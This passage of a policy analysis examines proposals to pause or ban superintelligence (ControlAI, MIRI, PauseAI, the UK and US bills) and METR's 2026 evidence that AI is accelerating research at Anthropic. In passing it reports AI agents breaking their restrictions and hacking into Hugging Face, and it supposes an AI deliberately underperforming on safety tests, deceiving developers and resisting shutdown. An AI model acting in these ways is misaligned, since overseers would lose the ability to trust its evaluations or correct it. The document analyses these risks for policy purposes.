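In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, invited people to find weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. It published the entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson, whose stricter moratorium on general AI came up earlier, as *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems*. A reviewer credited the entry with pointing out that countries had too little incentive to join the treaty system ControlAI designed for the first phase. Giftson conceded that even the revised plan could not guarantee twenty years without superintelligence.

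Another participant asked how the plan would work in China, and found trouble at every level:

- ControlAI relies on independent regulators, but Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and may come under pressure to overlook a favoured lab.
- Local officials gain from growth and prestige, so they may shield a local champion. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors.
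- A lab could train several models below the compute threshold and merge them into a more capable one.
- As China learns to make its own advanced chips, it has less to lose by leaving.

The participant thought China's civil nuclear industry was a better model than an independent regulator. Its regulators belong to Party-led ministries, but they are competent and international inspectors check their work. The participant also warned against assuming that China is the main obstacle, because the United States and its leading labs may currently be a bigger one.

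These weaknesses remain if AI improves slowly, but they do less damage. If one secret training run can lead to a takeover, a single corrupt official in Hebei is enough to defeat the treaty. If one run isn't enough for a takeover, inspectors who miss it can still catch the next one.

The same is true of deliberate cheating by a government. Suppose cheating would be worth G to a country if it succeeded, inspectors catch cheats with probability p, and a country that they catch loses S. Cheating pays when

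(1 − p) × G > p × S

If inspectors catch nine cheats out of ten, a penalty worth a ninth of the prize is enough to deter cheating. Trade sanctions could plausibly cost a cheat that much if the prize is a few years' head start in selling AI, but not if it is control of the world, which would also let the winner ignore the sanctions.

Without the dominance premise, governments would be less tempted to cheat on the treaty, but they would also lose the fear that might have led them to negotiate. A country that worries mainly about fraud and unemployment can deal with much of that through its own laws. ControlAI would therefore have to offer more in return for joining, from the beginning. The participant who studied China suggested access to markets and advanced chips, senior roles in GUARD, exclusive use of the best models that had passed safety tests, and a promise to share the profits from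 any safe and highly profitable AI.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's answer

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published its own draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Countries would postpone superintelligence until they had developed proper safeguards, which might take decades. The plan addresses incentives much more directly than ControlAI's. Members would stop work on superintelligence at home and try to keep other countries from pursuing it. They would begin with transparency and confidence-building, develop ways to verify compliance, and aim for at least as many members as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

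Countries that joined the coalition could get AI chips to run existing models, while those that refused might get none, and the coalition might disrupt their AI projects. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also deny AI chips to countries that don't sign. This works only if some world leaders are already very worried about superintelligence, because otherwise there would be no coalition to withhold the chips.

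The Institute also states the beliefs that set its plan apart from others, which makes the plan easier to test. It starts from the book's claim that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. That could be true even if AI took thirty years to reach superintelligence. Like the two campaigns' own arguments for extinction, the claim doesn't depend on strong self-improvement, but it does require either one dominant system or several that together displace humans.

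For readers who find near-certain extinction hard to believe, the Institute points to the many experts who put the risk at around 10% and asks how governments should respond to that. This argument is much like PauseAI's argument about the plane and has the same weakness, since some of the experts behind the 10% figure may expect a fast takeover.

The Institute also lists economic, military and misuse risks, which would remain even if both premises were false. But this agreement is as poorly suited to protecting jobs or preventing bioweapons as the terms of PauseAI's pause are. Military risks come closer to justifying a treaty, because no country wants to disarm alone, but a treaty about weapons would be quite different from this one.

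The agreement would also have large drawbacks, which the Institute admits. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The Institute also accepts that the agreement would open some routes to authoritarian rule, though it thinks fewer than the present course does. People who reject the dominance premise should mind losing the American lead less, because in their view it could never have brought control of the world. But they also have less reason to demand that anyone give it up. Without that premise, the strongest remaining demand is a halt on systems that nobody can control, backed by restrictions on chips. Only a separate, immediate danger could justify disrupting another country's AI projects by force.

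### Twenty years, or until a review?

ControlAI wants time to build international institutions and a science of safe AI. Both are slow work, so it makes sense to ask for a long period, but that doesn't explain why it should be twenty years rather than twelve or forty. Scher also thinks researchers might need a lot of time to learn how to align AI. He contrasts this with plans in which American companies race ahead of China and then have only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* wanted to add a phase for enhancing human intelligence, which could easily take longer than twenty years if it meant waiting for children to grow up.

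One advantage of a long minimum term is that companies can't lobby every year for an early end. A long term makes most sense if strong self-improvement is possible, because a government that lifts the ban too early may then be unable to correct its mistake. If AI improves gradually, officials will probably know a great deal by 2035 that ControlAI couldn't have known in 2024.

Some other proposals make the timing of a pause depend on evidence. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review proposals made since 2023 and recommend a conditional treaty. According to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, governments would pause AI when their AI safety institutes judged its risks, including loss of control, unacceptable. That suits a world where an AI takeover would be slow, but only if the institutes notice the risks in time. An AI that deliberately did badly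 on their tests could delay the pause until a pause was harder to impose.

It would be safer to start the ban before anyone is close to superintelligence and review it every few years, with the ban continuing unless members agree to relax it. A deadlocked meeting would then leave the ban in place. The proposal for a twenty-year ban still holds if regular reviews replace the fixed term. The international commission could carry out the reviews. The tribunal also becomes more useful if AI develops slowly, because international court cases often take years.

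Reviews would have to tighten the rules as well as relax them. One commenter thought the plan's main weakness was that regulating and monitoring large data centres does little to stop progress in algorithms. Over twenty years this could matter enormously. Suppose a model needs 10^25 FLOP today, and researchers find ways to halve that requirement every year:

10^25 FLOP ÷ 2^20 ≈ 10^19 FLOP

A data centre just below ControlAI's licence threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second could perform that much computation in about a minute and a half. If the requirement halved only every two years, the computation would still take little more than a day. A ban on large training runs would probably slow this research but wouldn't stop it. A fixed compute limit therefore can't prevent superintelligence for twenty years, even if AI never improves itself.

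The reviewers would also need a way to measure how intelligent an AI is, or they could only guess how far to move the limit. ControlAI leaves most of this science to the third phase, after it has secured the bans and the treaty. But its first-phase laws already forbid AI from surpassing human intelligence, so the work should begin in that phase. The demand for this science is still sound, and it would be easier to meet in a slow world, where scientists could test their measurements on a long series of gradually improving systems.

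### What would GUARD be for?

Readers of *A Narrow Path* describe GUARD in ways that suggest either a research institute or a monopoly, which need very different justifications. The participant who studied China calls it a global alignment project. A commenter on the plan saw it as a kind of Manhattan Project for intelligence, combined with a ban on competitors, and suggested that it could win over the industry by selling shares and subscriptions to its models.

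The research institute is easy to defend, and the case for it doesn't depend on how fast AI improves or whether anyone could dominate. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, calls for countries to pool money and expertise in a "CERN for AI Safety", named after the European physics laboratory. If several countries face the same unsolved problem, working on it separately is wasteful, and a safety method that one of them discovers may protect all the others.

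Most of the case for a monopoly depends on dominance. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* argues that the first state with a decisive AI could threaten all the others. Because nobody can easily tell when a rival is about to reach that point, states may attack early, perhaps even with nuclear weapons, to avoid permanent subordination. A shared programme under international oversight would remove the reason to attack. This argument fails if no AI can be decisive.

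Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* relies partly on the same premise, since one of its aims is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence and becoming a world dictatorship. It also gives other reasons for a joint project, which could hold back the military uses of AI, ban especially dangerous ones, and protect its trained models from theft more easily. These are good reasons to have few, well-guarded laboratories, though governments could demand strict security from several licensed labs without merging them. A single laboratory could also give whoever runs it a dangerous amount of power.

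In their 2023 policy paper, *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil had proposed a joint laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, that would be exempt from the compute cap. A reader of their draft treaty, which left the consortium out, thought this exemption was a very bad idea. The reader argued that if the cap is low enough that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If the cap is higher than that, exceeding it is unsafe for the consortium too, because an escaped AI is dangerous no matter who built it.

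This is a strong objection if the world might not recover from a single mistake above the cap. Without the assumption of a fast takeover, the exemption is as defensible as the research runs that PauseAI's agency could license, but the main reason for giving it to only one laboratory disappears. GUARD would still be justified as a shared safety institute, perhaps with permission to study models somewhat above the limit, but not as the only body in the world allowed to build the most powerful AI.

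## 2025 and 2026: the campaigns' demands become bills

ControlAI wrote *A Narrow Path* for governments, but somebody still had to get governments to read it. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, its campaign from 2025 onwards, has two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that could lead to it. The second is to explain them to everyone with a part in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and persuade each of them to take a position. ControlAI offers four policies that a country could adopt on its own:

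1. Ban the deliberate development of superintelligence.
2. Prohibit dangerous capabilities and precursors, such as automated AI research and hacking.
3. Make companies show, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities.
4. License advanced AI development.

These are mostly the four prohibitions of 2024 in a shorter form, and the verdicts on those carry over. But the first policy covers only "deliberate" development of superintelligence. ControlAI argues that developers can't tell how intelligent a system will be until they have built it, so a lab might build superintelligence without meaning to, and the policy wouldn't apply. This gap is small if AI improves slowly, because a lab that keeps going for years after its models have overtaken its staff can hardly call the result an accident. If AI can leap ahead within months, the gap is much bigger, and the other three policies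 have to close it.

ControlAI wants countries to pass these laws at home before building pressure for a treaty. That order makes more sense without the dominance premise, as does PauseAI's call for countries to pause without waiting for a treaty.

Within three months of starting a pilot campaign in Britain, ControlAI had public support from more than 20 MPs and peers, over a third of those it had briefed. Support in Britain has since grown several times over, and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers have joined. But the position they took is milder than the plan. ControlAI describes its early supporters as recognising that AI poses an extinction risk and backing binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which a lawmaker could do and still vote against a ban on superintelligence.

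### A broken promise and a one-sentence ban

PauseAI also made a demand that does not depend on any view about AI takeover. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other AI companies had promised to report publicly on what their models could do, what risks they posed and who outside the company had tested them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, available in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. That August, PauseAI released an open letter in which 60 British MPs and peers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promise. They wanted the company to publish safety evaluations when it releases a model and to say which governments and independent testers have examined it. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

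This demand doesn't depend on a fast takeover, and even someone who expects AI to stop improving next year could sign the letter. It is also a small demand, because a company could publish a frank report about a dangerous model and release the model anyway.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is more ambitious and even shorter. In one sentence, its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably. The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. A brief preamble lists concerns including economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and control, national security and extinction, but does not mention AI improving itself.

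Aguirre, the Institute's head, gives the same two conditions in an endorsement on ControlAI's campaign site, and by March 2026 they were on PauseAI's homepage too. For PauseAI they were an improvement on the TIME essay's condition for resuming training. A sceptic about fast takeover could have considered that condition already met, but would still have a reason to wait under the new ones.

Requiring public buy-in also fixes a weakness in PauseAI's argument about jobs, which is that proof of safety would not protect them. Under the *Statement*, people could refuse safe superintelligence just to keep their jobs.

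Scientific consensus is harder to determine, and the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 were far from it. Slow progress would help, because researchers could see how several generations of AI behave before deciding about the next. Consensus also allows for some doubt, so it is easier to reach than the guarantee PauseAI asked for in its treaty proposal. The ban as written does not depend on either fast-takeover premise, provided that superintelligence would be dangerous or unwelcome even if it arrived slowly.

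### Westminster

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking for his support. The signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties.

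ControlAI published the letter, so it was clearly campaigning for the bill, but it is unclear whether it helped write it. ControlAI says it has drafted bills for both Britain and the United States, but its description of the Direct Institutional Plan does not link those drafts to Sobel's bill or to the American bill introduced the same month. Unless evidence of a link emerges, both bills are best attributed to the politicians who introduced them.

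The signatories call superintelligence a "national and international security threat" and want Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement through a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition is close to the smaller membership that still makes sense for the campaigns' treaties without the dominance premise.

A British ban would also have some effect by itself, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the work might move to California, and Britain would then lose jobs and tax revenue.

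The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that ministers want Britain to be a global leader on AI regulation but are struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

The Commons listed the bill for second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs reached it. Bills like this one wait behind others on a Friday, and if time runs out a single MP can block one by calling out "object", so few become law without the government's help. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026), published on 18 November, suggests by the word "first" that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill five days earlier. This evidence is weak, because *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced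 AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had announced what may be the same debate for the evening of 26 October. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, wants much the same as Sobel, namely restrictions on developing superintelligent AI and an international agreement.

Sobel's ban does not depend on the fast-takeover premises if the final text limits "superintelligence" to AI that people could not control. A broader definition could extend the ban to ordinary commercial models, as the American bill shows.

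### What counts as superintelligence?

Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. They introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

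Their definition of superintelligence differs from the campaigns' definitions, and it changed between the early summary and the bill.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| ControlAI's campaign site | AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation |
| Direct Institutional Plan | AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
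| Sanders and Casar's early summary | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity |
| Their bill, as introduced | AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |

The early version of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar set out in a one-page summary, would have covered AI that merely matches human ability. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI about as able as a human. If it did, the summary's definition would have made Astra illegal on the day of its release.

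The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026) gives the two definitions in the introduced bill. The first is still broad. "Most" could mean 51% of tasks, and the comparison might be with an average person or with the best expert in each field. If self-improvement would take AI from average human ability to far beyond the experts within months, the law would work about equally well whichever comparison a court chose. If progress were slow, comparing AI with an average person could ban models for decades before anyone lost the ability to control them. In that case, this part of the ban is justified only with a higher threshold, such as the one in the *Statement*.

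The second definition is better because it describes the harm that everyone wants to avoid, and it doesn't depend on how fast the AI became capable. It partly depends on dominance, since one system could hardly disempower humanity if equally strong rivals kept it in check. But a single system might still destroy humanity with an engineered disease, which wouldn't require military superiority. The larger gap is that the definition leaves out Carlsmith's scenario, in which many AI systems disempower humanity together. Congress could cover that scenario by adding a few words about systems acting in combination.

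Nobody could test for this ability directly, so a regulator would have to infer it from skills such as hacking and persuasion. Developers would dispute those inferences.

The ban is also permanent. ControlAI asked for twenty years and the *Statement* set two conditions for ending its ban, but Sanders and Casar set none. Congress can repeal any law, so "permanent" means only that the ban has no expiry date. Their reasons for the ban concern machines that people cannot control. If researchers learned to control such machines, those reasons would no longer support the ban, whatever the speed of progress, so the ban has an implicit condition for lifting it.

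### A pause until the office opens

The Act would immediately pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained using 10^25 operations or more. PauseAI and ControlAI both use that number, which is far below the number of operations used to train today's largest models. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

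This pause ends once enough administrative requirements are met, whereas PauseAI's lasts until a scientific problem is solved. That makes this one much easier to defend if AI advances slowly. The sponsors argue that companies should not train stronger models before there are any rules, and people can agree with that without expecting an intelligence explosion.

How long would it take? Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main rule on mortgages in January 2013, two and a half years after the law. Training compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, so an equally long pause would cost the labs

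5^2.5 ≈ 56

times growth in compute. That is a heavy price for people who think the next few models will be safe. They could reduce it by raising the threshold above today's models, so that companies could keep improving existing systems while the department wrote its rules. The pause stands with that change.

A president could also manipulate the condition for ending the pause. Few agencies fill every post, so a president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts vacant. A president who wanted it over could quickly staff the department with people who would write lenient rules. Neither problem has anything to do with AI takeover, but both would matter more if the pause were the last chance to prevent one.

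The charters resemble ControlAI's licences and, like them, are still justified if the compute threshold is raised. People who break the bans could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare these to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is reasonable for building a system that could destroy humanity, but much less so for training a slightly larger chatbot during the pause.

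### The warning signs

The most contested part of the Act concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. This table lists five of the six, and the last column gives the verdict on banning each one if both fast-takeover premises are false.

| Trait | Danger that remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | People lose track of how labs build new models | Stands as a rule about oversight |
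| Can hack into computers | Break-ins, by criminals or by the AI itself | Stands with exceptions for security work |
| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | One person with one model kills a great many people | Stands |
| Can deceive humans | Developers can't trust their own tests | Stands for deception that nobody asked for |
| Can modify its own functions | An AI changes after inspectors have approved it | Stands for unapproved changes |

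The sponsors would also have the new department supervise the removal of other dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a command to shut down.

Most of these verdicts are "stands with changed terms" because the Act would ban abilities, while the danger usually lies in how an AI uses them. For example, any AI that can play poker can deceive humans. Under the Direct Institutional Plan, a company could keep a capable model if it showed that the model won't use the forbidden capability, a standard that a useful system could meet far more easily. Weapons are the exception, because someone who stole a model could train away its refusals, and then only its ability would matter.

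Reason, a libertarian magazine, published the sharpest criticism of this clause in November 2026. Its author, Del Schlangen, argues as follows:

1. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the traits. This includes systems that a company uses only internally.
2. Automating AI research is one of the traits, and hacking is another.
3. When they introduced the Act, the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI".
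4. So, by the sponsors' own account, the Act would outlaw models that frontier labs have already developed.

Schlangen is right about hacking. On research, the text refers to automating "the process" of AI research and development, so a lawyer for the labs could argue that a model which does part of the process has not automated it. Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, which is well short of the whole process.

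The alternative test, whether a system "greatly accelerates" research, is less comforting. Suppose the AI finishes its 26% instantly and everything else takes as long as before. A project then takes 74% of its former time, so it goes about 1.35 times as fast:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Some judges might not call that great. But five months earlier the share was 1%, which gives a speed-up of about 1.01 times. At 50% the work would go twice as fast, and at 80% five times as fast. If the trend continued, even a lenient court would probably have to apply the ban to frontier models before long.

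In defense of the Act, Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from the ones it left alone. The Act would leave narrow systems alone, but not a general model that can hack. The sponsors' summary offers a better defense. It says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company could keep its model and take out the forbidden part. This might work for biological weapons, since a developer can leave the relevant material out of the training data. It would hardly work for AI research, which draws on the same programming and reasoning abilities that customers pay for.

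The supporters could also accept the objection and say that banning today's most capable models is the point. Sanders comes close to this when he says that companies which admit they are losing control should not be making their products even more advanced. Whether that is reasonable depends on the trait in question. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face when Sanders and Casar announced the Act, so the case for restricting hacking does not rest on "what tomorrow's AI might do", in the words of Schlangen's headline. The case for banning research ability mostly does rest on future AI. Like the case for ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs, it is much weaker if self-improvement can't get out of control before lawmakers have time to respond.

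Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent. This part of the Act is easier to defend. A lab that trains a giant model without knowing what it will be able to do may never intend to build anything forbidden. ControlAI's ban on "deliberate" development would miss that case, but a recklessness standard covers it. However, current models already have traits on the Act's list, so the standard could criminalize engineers for doing their normal jobs unless Congress first narrows the list.

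### What the sponsors and their critics assume

The reasons that Sanders and Casar gave in September have little to do with a fast takeover. In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue from recent events:

1. AI companies' leaders admit that they don't fully understand their technology and are losing control of it.
2. Over 1,000 of OpenAI's agents broke their restrictions in July, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.
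3. AI has helped to create new viruses, so it might help someone make a bioweapon that kills tens of millions.
4. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, but have not backed this up with meaningful steps.
5. A handful of technology oligarchs should not decide humanity's future.

On a call with reporters, Sanders compared the possible disaster to Chernobyl or a pandemic. The world survived those catastrophes. The risk of another on that scale is enough to justify licences, inspections and perhaps a pause, but not by itself a permanent ban on superintelligence. To justify the ban, the sponsors also claim that AI is an existential threat. Like ControlAI, they say little about how the small losses of control would lead to the final one.

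The dominance premise appears more clearly on the other side. In the week of the bill's introduction, Donald Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that America was well ahead of China. He had decided to call all AI "superintelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. If a lead in AI can't give one country lasting power over the rest, the main reason for refusing to slow down becomes much weaker. Casar reported similar pressure from people in the technology industry, who object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Even if a lead couldn't bring lasting power, they would still have a point about lost business.

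Some safety advocates hesitated too. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. So opponents of this bill may still take the danger seriously, and its supporters needn't believe in an intelligence explosion.

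### What the supporters believe

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the Act. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes both, and neither says how fast a catastrophe would happen. Uribe's argument requires only that the worst outcome be bad enough and likely enough. Scholz's claim requires a much higher probability of disaster, and the possibility of a fast takeover may well contribute to that probability.

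ControlAI's own endorsers give a slightly larger sample. Its campaign site carries statements from six people besides the general warning about extinction:

- Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, worries about unsafe development, deployment and misuse.
- Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, thinks the companies aren't taking safety seriously enough.
- Yuval Noah Harari, the historian, expects a superintelligence to set its own goals and deceive people to reach them.
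- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects that developers don't understand what they are building and have no concrete plan to control it.
- Aguirre wants superintelligence to be safe, controllable and wanted by the public before anyone builds it.
- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, demands hard limits on "recursively self-improving" AI.

Only Yampolskiy bases the demand on self-improvement, and none of the six says that one system or country would come to dominate the rest. ControlAI chose these statements, presumably for their effect on the public, so they may understate how much its supporters think about fast takeover. Still, they show that prominent people can back the campaign for other reasons.

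Food & Water Watch campaigns on water, food and energy, and AI data centres use a lot of water and electricity. Yet in its petition *Congress*, the group asks people to support the Act because top AI scientists put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10%. This is the first half of PauseAI's plane argument, and here too, someone who rejects fast takeover can't take the number at face value. If the group had supported the Act to save water, a law about water would more easily reassure it, but by arguing from extinction it has tied its support to that number.

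In January 2025 YouGov asked 2,344 British adults about AI laws on behalf of ControlAI. It found that 87% favoured making developers prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. Three quarters wanted to prohibit AI that can escape its environment, while 63% wanted to prohibit AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful. Support was therefore somewhat higher for containment than for a ban on self-improvement, and the two demands rank in the same order when we remove the fast-takeover premises.

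The large majorities YouGov found are evidence that the demands are popular, but not that any particular argument for them is. Respondents said which laws they wanted but not why, and someone could support a ban on smarter-than-human AI because they fear extinction, worry about their job or dislike Silicon Valley. A poll could separate these reasons by asking supporters whether they would still want the ban if AI improved only gradually, or if several countries had equally good systems.

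Since September, Casar has moved towards the demand that relies most on self-improvement. In early November, a day after the evaluator METR published an estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. When it came to the mechanics of a ban, he referred people to the bill that he and Sanders had already introduced. Schlangen notes that the Act mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it.

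The skinny bill does not define "RSI", and what it would ban depends on the definition. If RSI means a self-reinforcing process that produces superintelligence within months, then in a world without strong self-improvement the bill would ban something that never happens. If it means AI doing research that leads to better AI, the bill would ban what every leading lab already does routinely. Casar's stated reason, that RSI should not go ahead "unabated" until people have better control of the situation, supports a third version of the ban, in which labs may use AI for research only as far as their staff can follow and check the work. The case for that limit does not depend on how fast AI progresses.

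## 2025 and 2026: evidence for and against the two premises

METR's estimate, published the day before Casar's post, is the most detailed public evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR's staff work inside the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

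The main measure in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose in the nineteen months before that.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
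|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's index scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores of models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

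The 80% figure is a judgement that readers have to take largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including details of what might slow the research down. The benchmarks also mostly test well-specified tasks, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to messier work, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

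Even so, nobody can now reasonably reject the weak form of self-improvement, since a speed-up of just 1.1 times would satisfy it.

Anthropic's statements are consistent with METR's. The company had already warned about self-improvement in June 2026. In its filing for a public share sale, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that meeting the threshold requires progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. A company about to sell shares might want to look this advanced, but it also has a legal duty to warn investors, so the filing isn't simply advertising.

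In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

### Ten times the researchers, twice the progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra's estimate goes like this:

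1. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute and on the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, research labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times.
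3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is surprisingly close. But when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it criticised the company for relying on a staff survey. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had found that people answer such questions badly. In July, METR (2026) considered the possibility that AI makes people more than twenty times faster at writing code that is only 5 to 20% as valuable as normal code. At 5%, twenty times as much code is worth the same as a researcher's normal output.

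In July, METR guessed that overall research would double in speed once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. This differs from Cotra's figure of ten times mainly because of the first and third steps, which are the least certain. In April, Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, had thought even a fourfold gain very unlikely, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. So either the evidence or researchers' estimates have changed quickly, and it isn't easy to tell which.

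Cotra's calculation alarmed many readers, but it also contains an argument against an explosion. If labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, each further doubling of the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times as much research labour. AI could supply that labour for a while, but the amount needed rises quickly.

Anthropic may also have bought part of the acceleration. Karthik Tadepalli, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas will want to give them more computing power to test those ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

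software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and Anthropic doubles its research compute to match, progress also doubles, but the labour contributes a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and the extra compute contributes the other 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, its labour accounts for about 44%, which is one way to reach Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is less than half.

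Anthropic may have wanted the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, which matters for deciding who deserves the credit. Even so, if research needs more chips as well as more ideas, governments can slow it by restricting chips, and self-improvement is less likely to accelerate too quickly for anyone to act. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle whether research needs more chips, because a company can keep the growth of its training runs steady while using much more compute for experiments.

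### Which research tasks can AI do?

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It also finds that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

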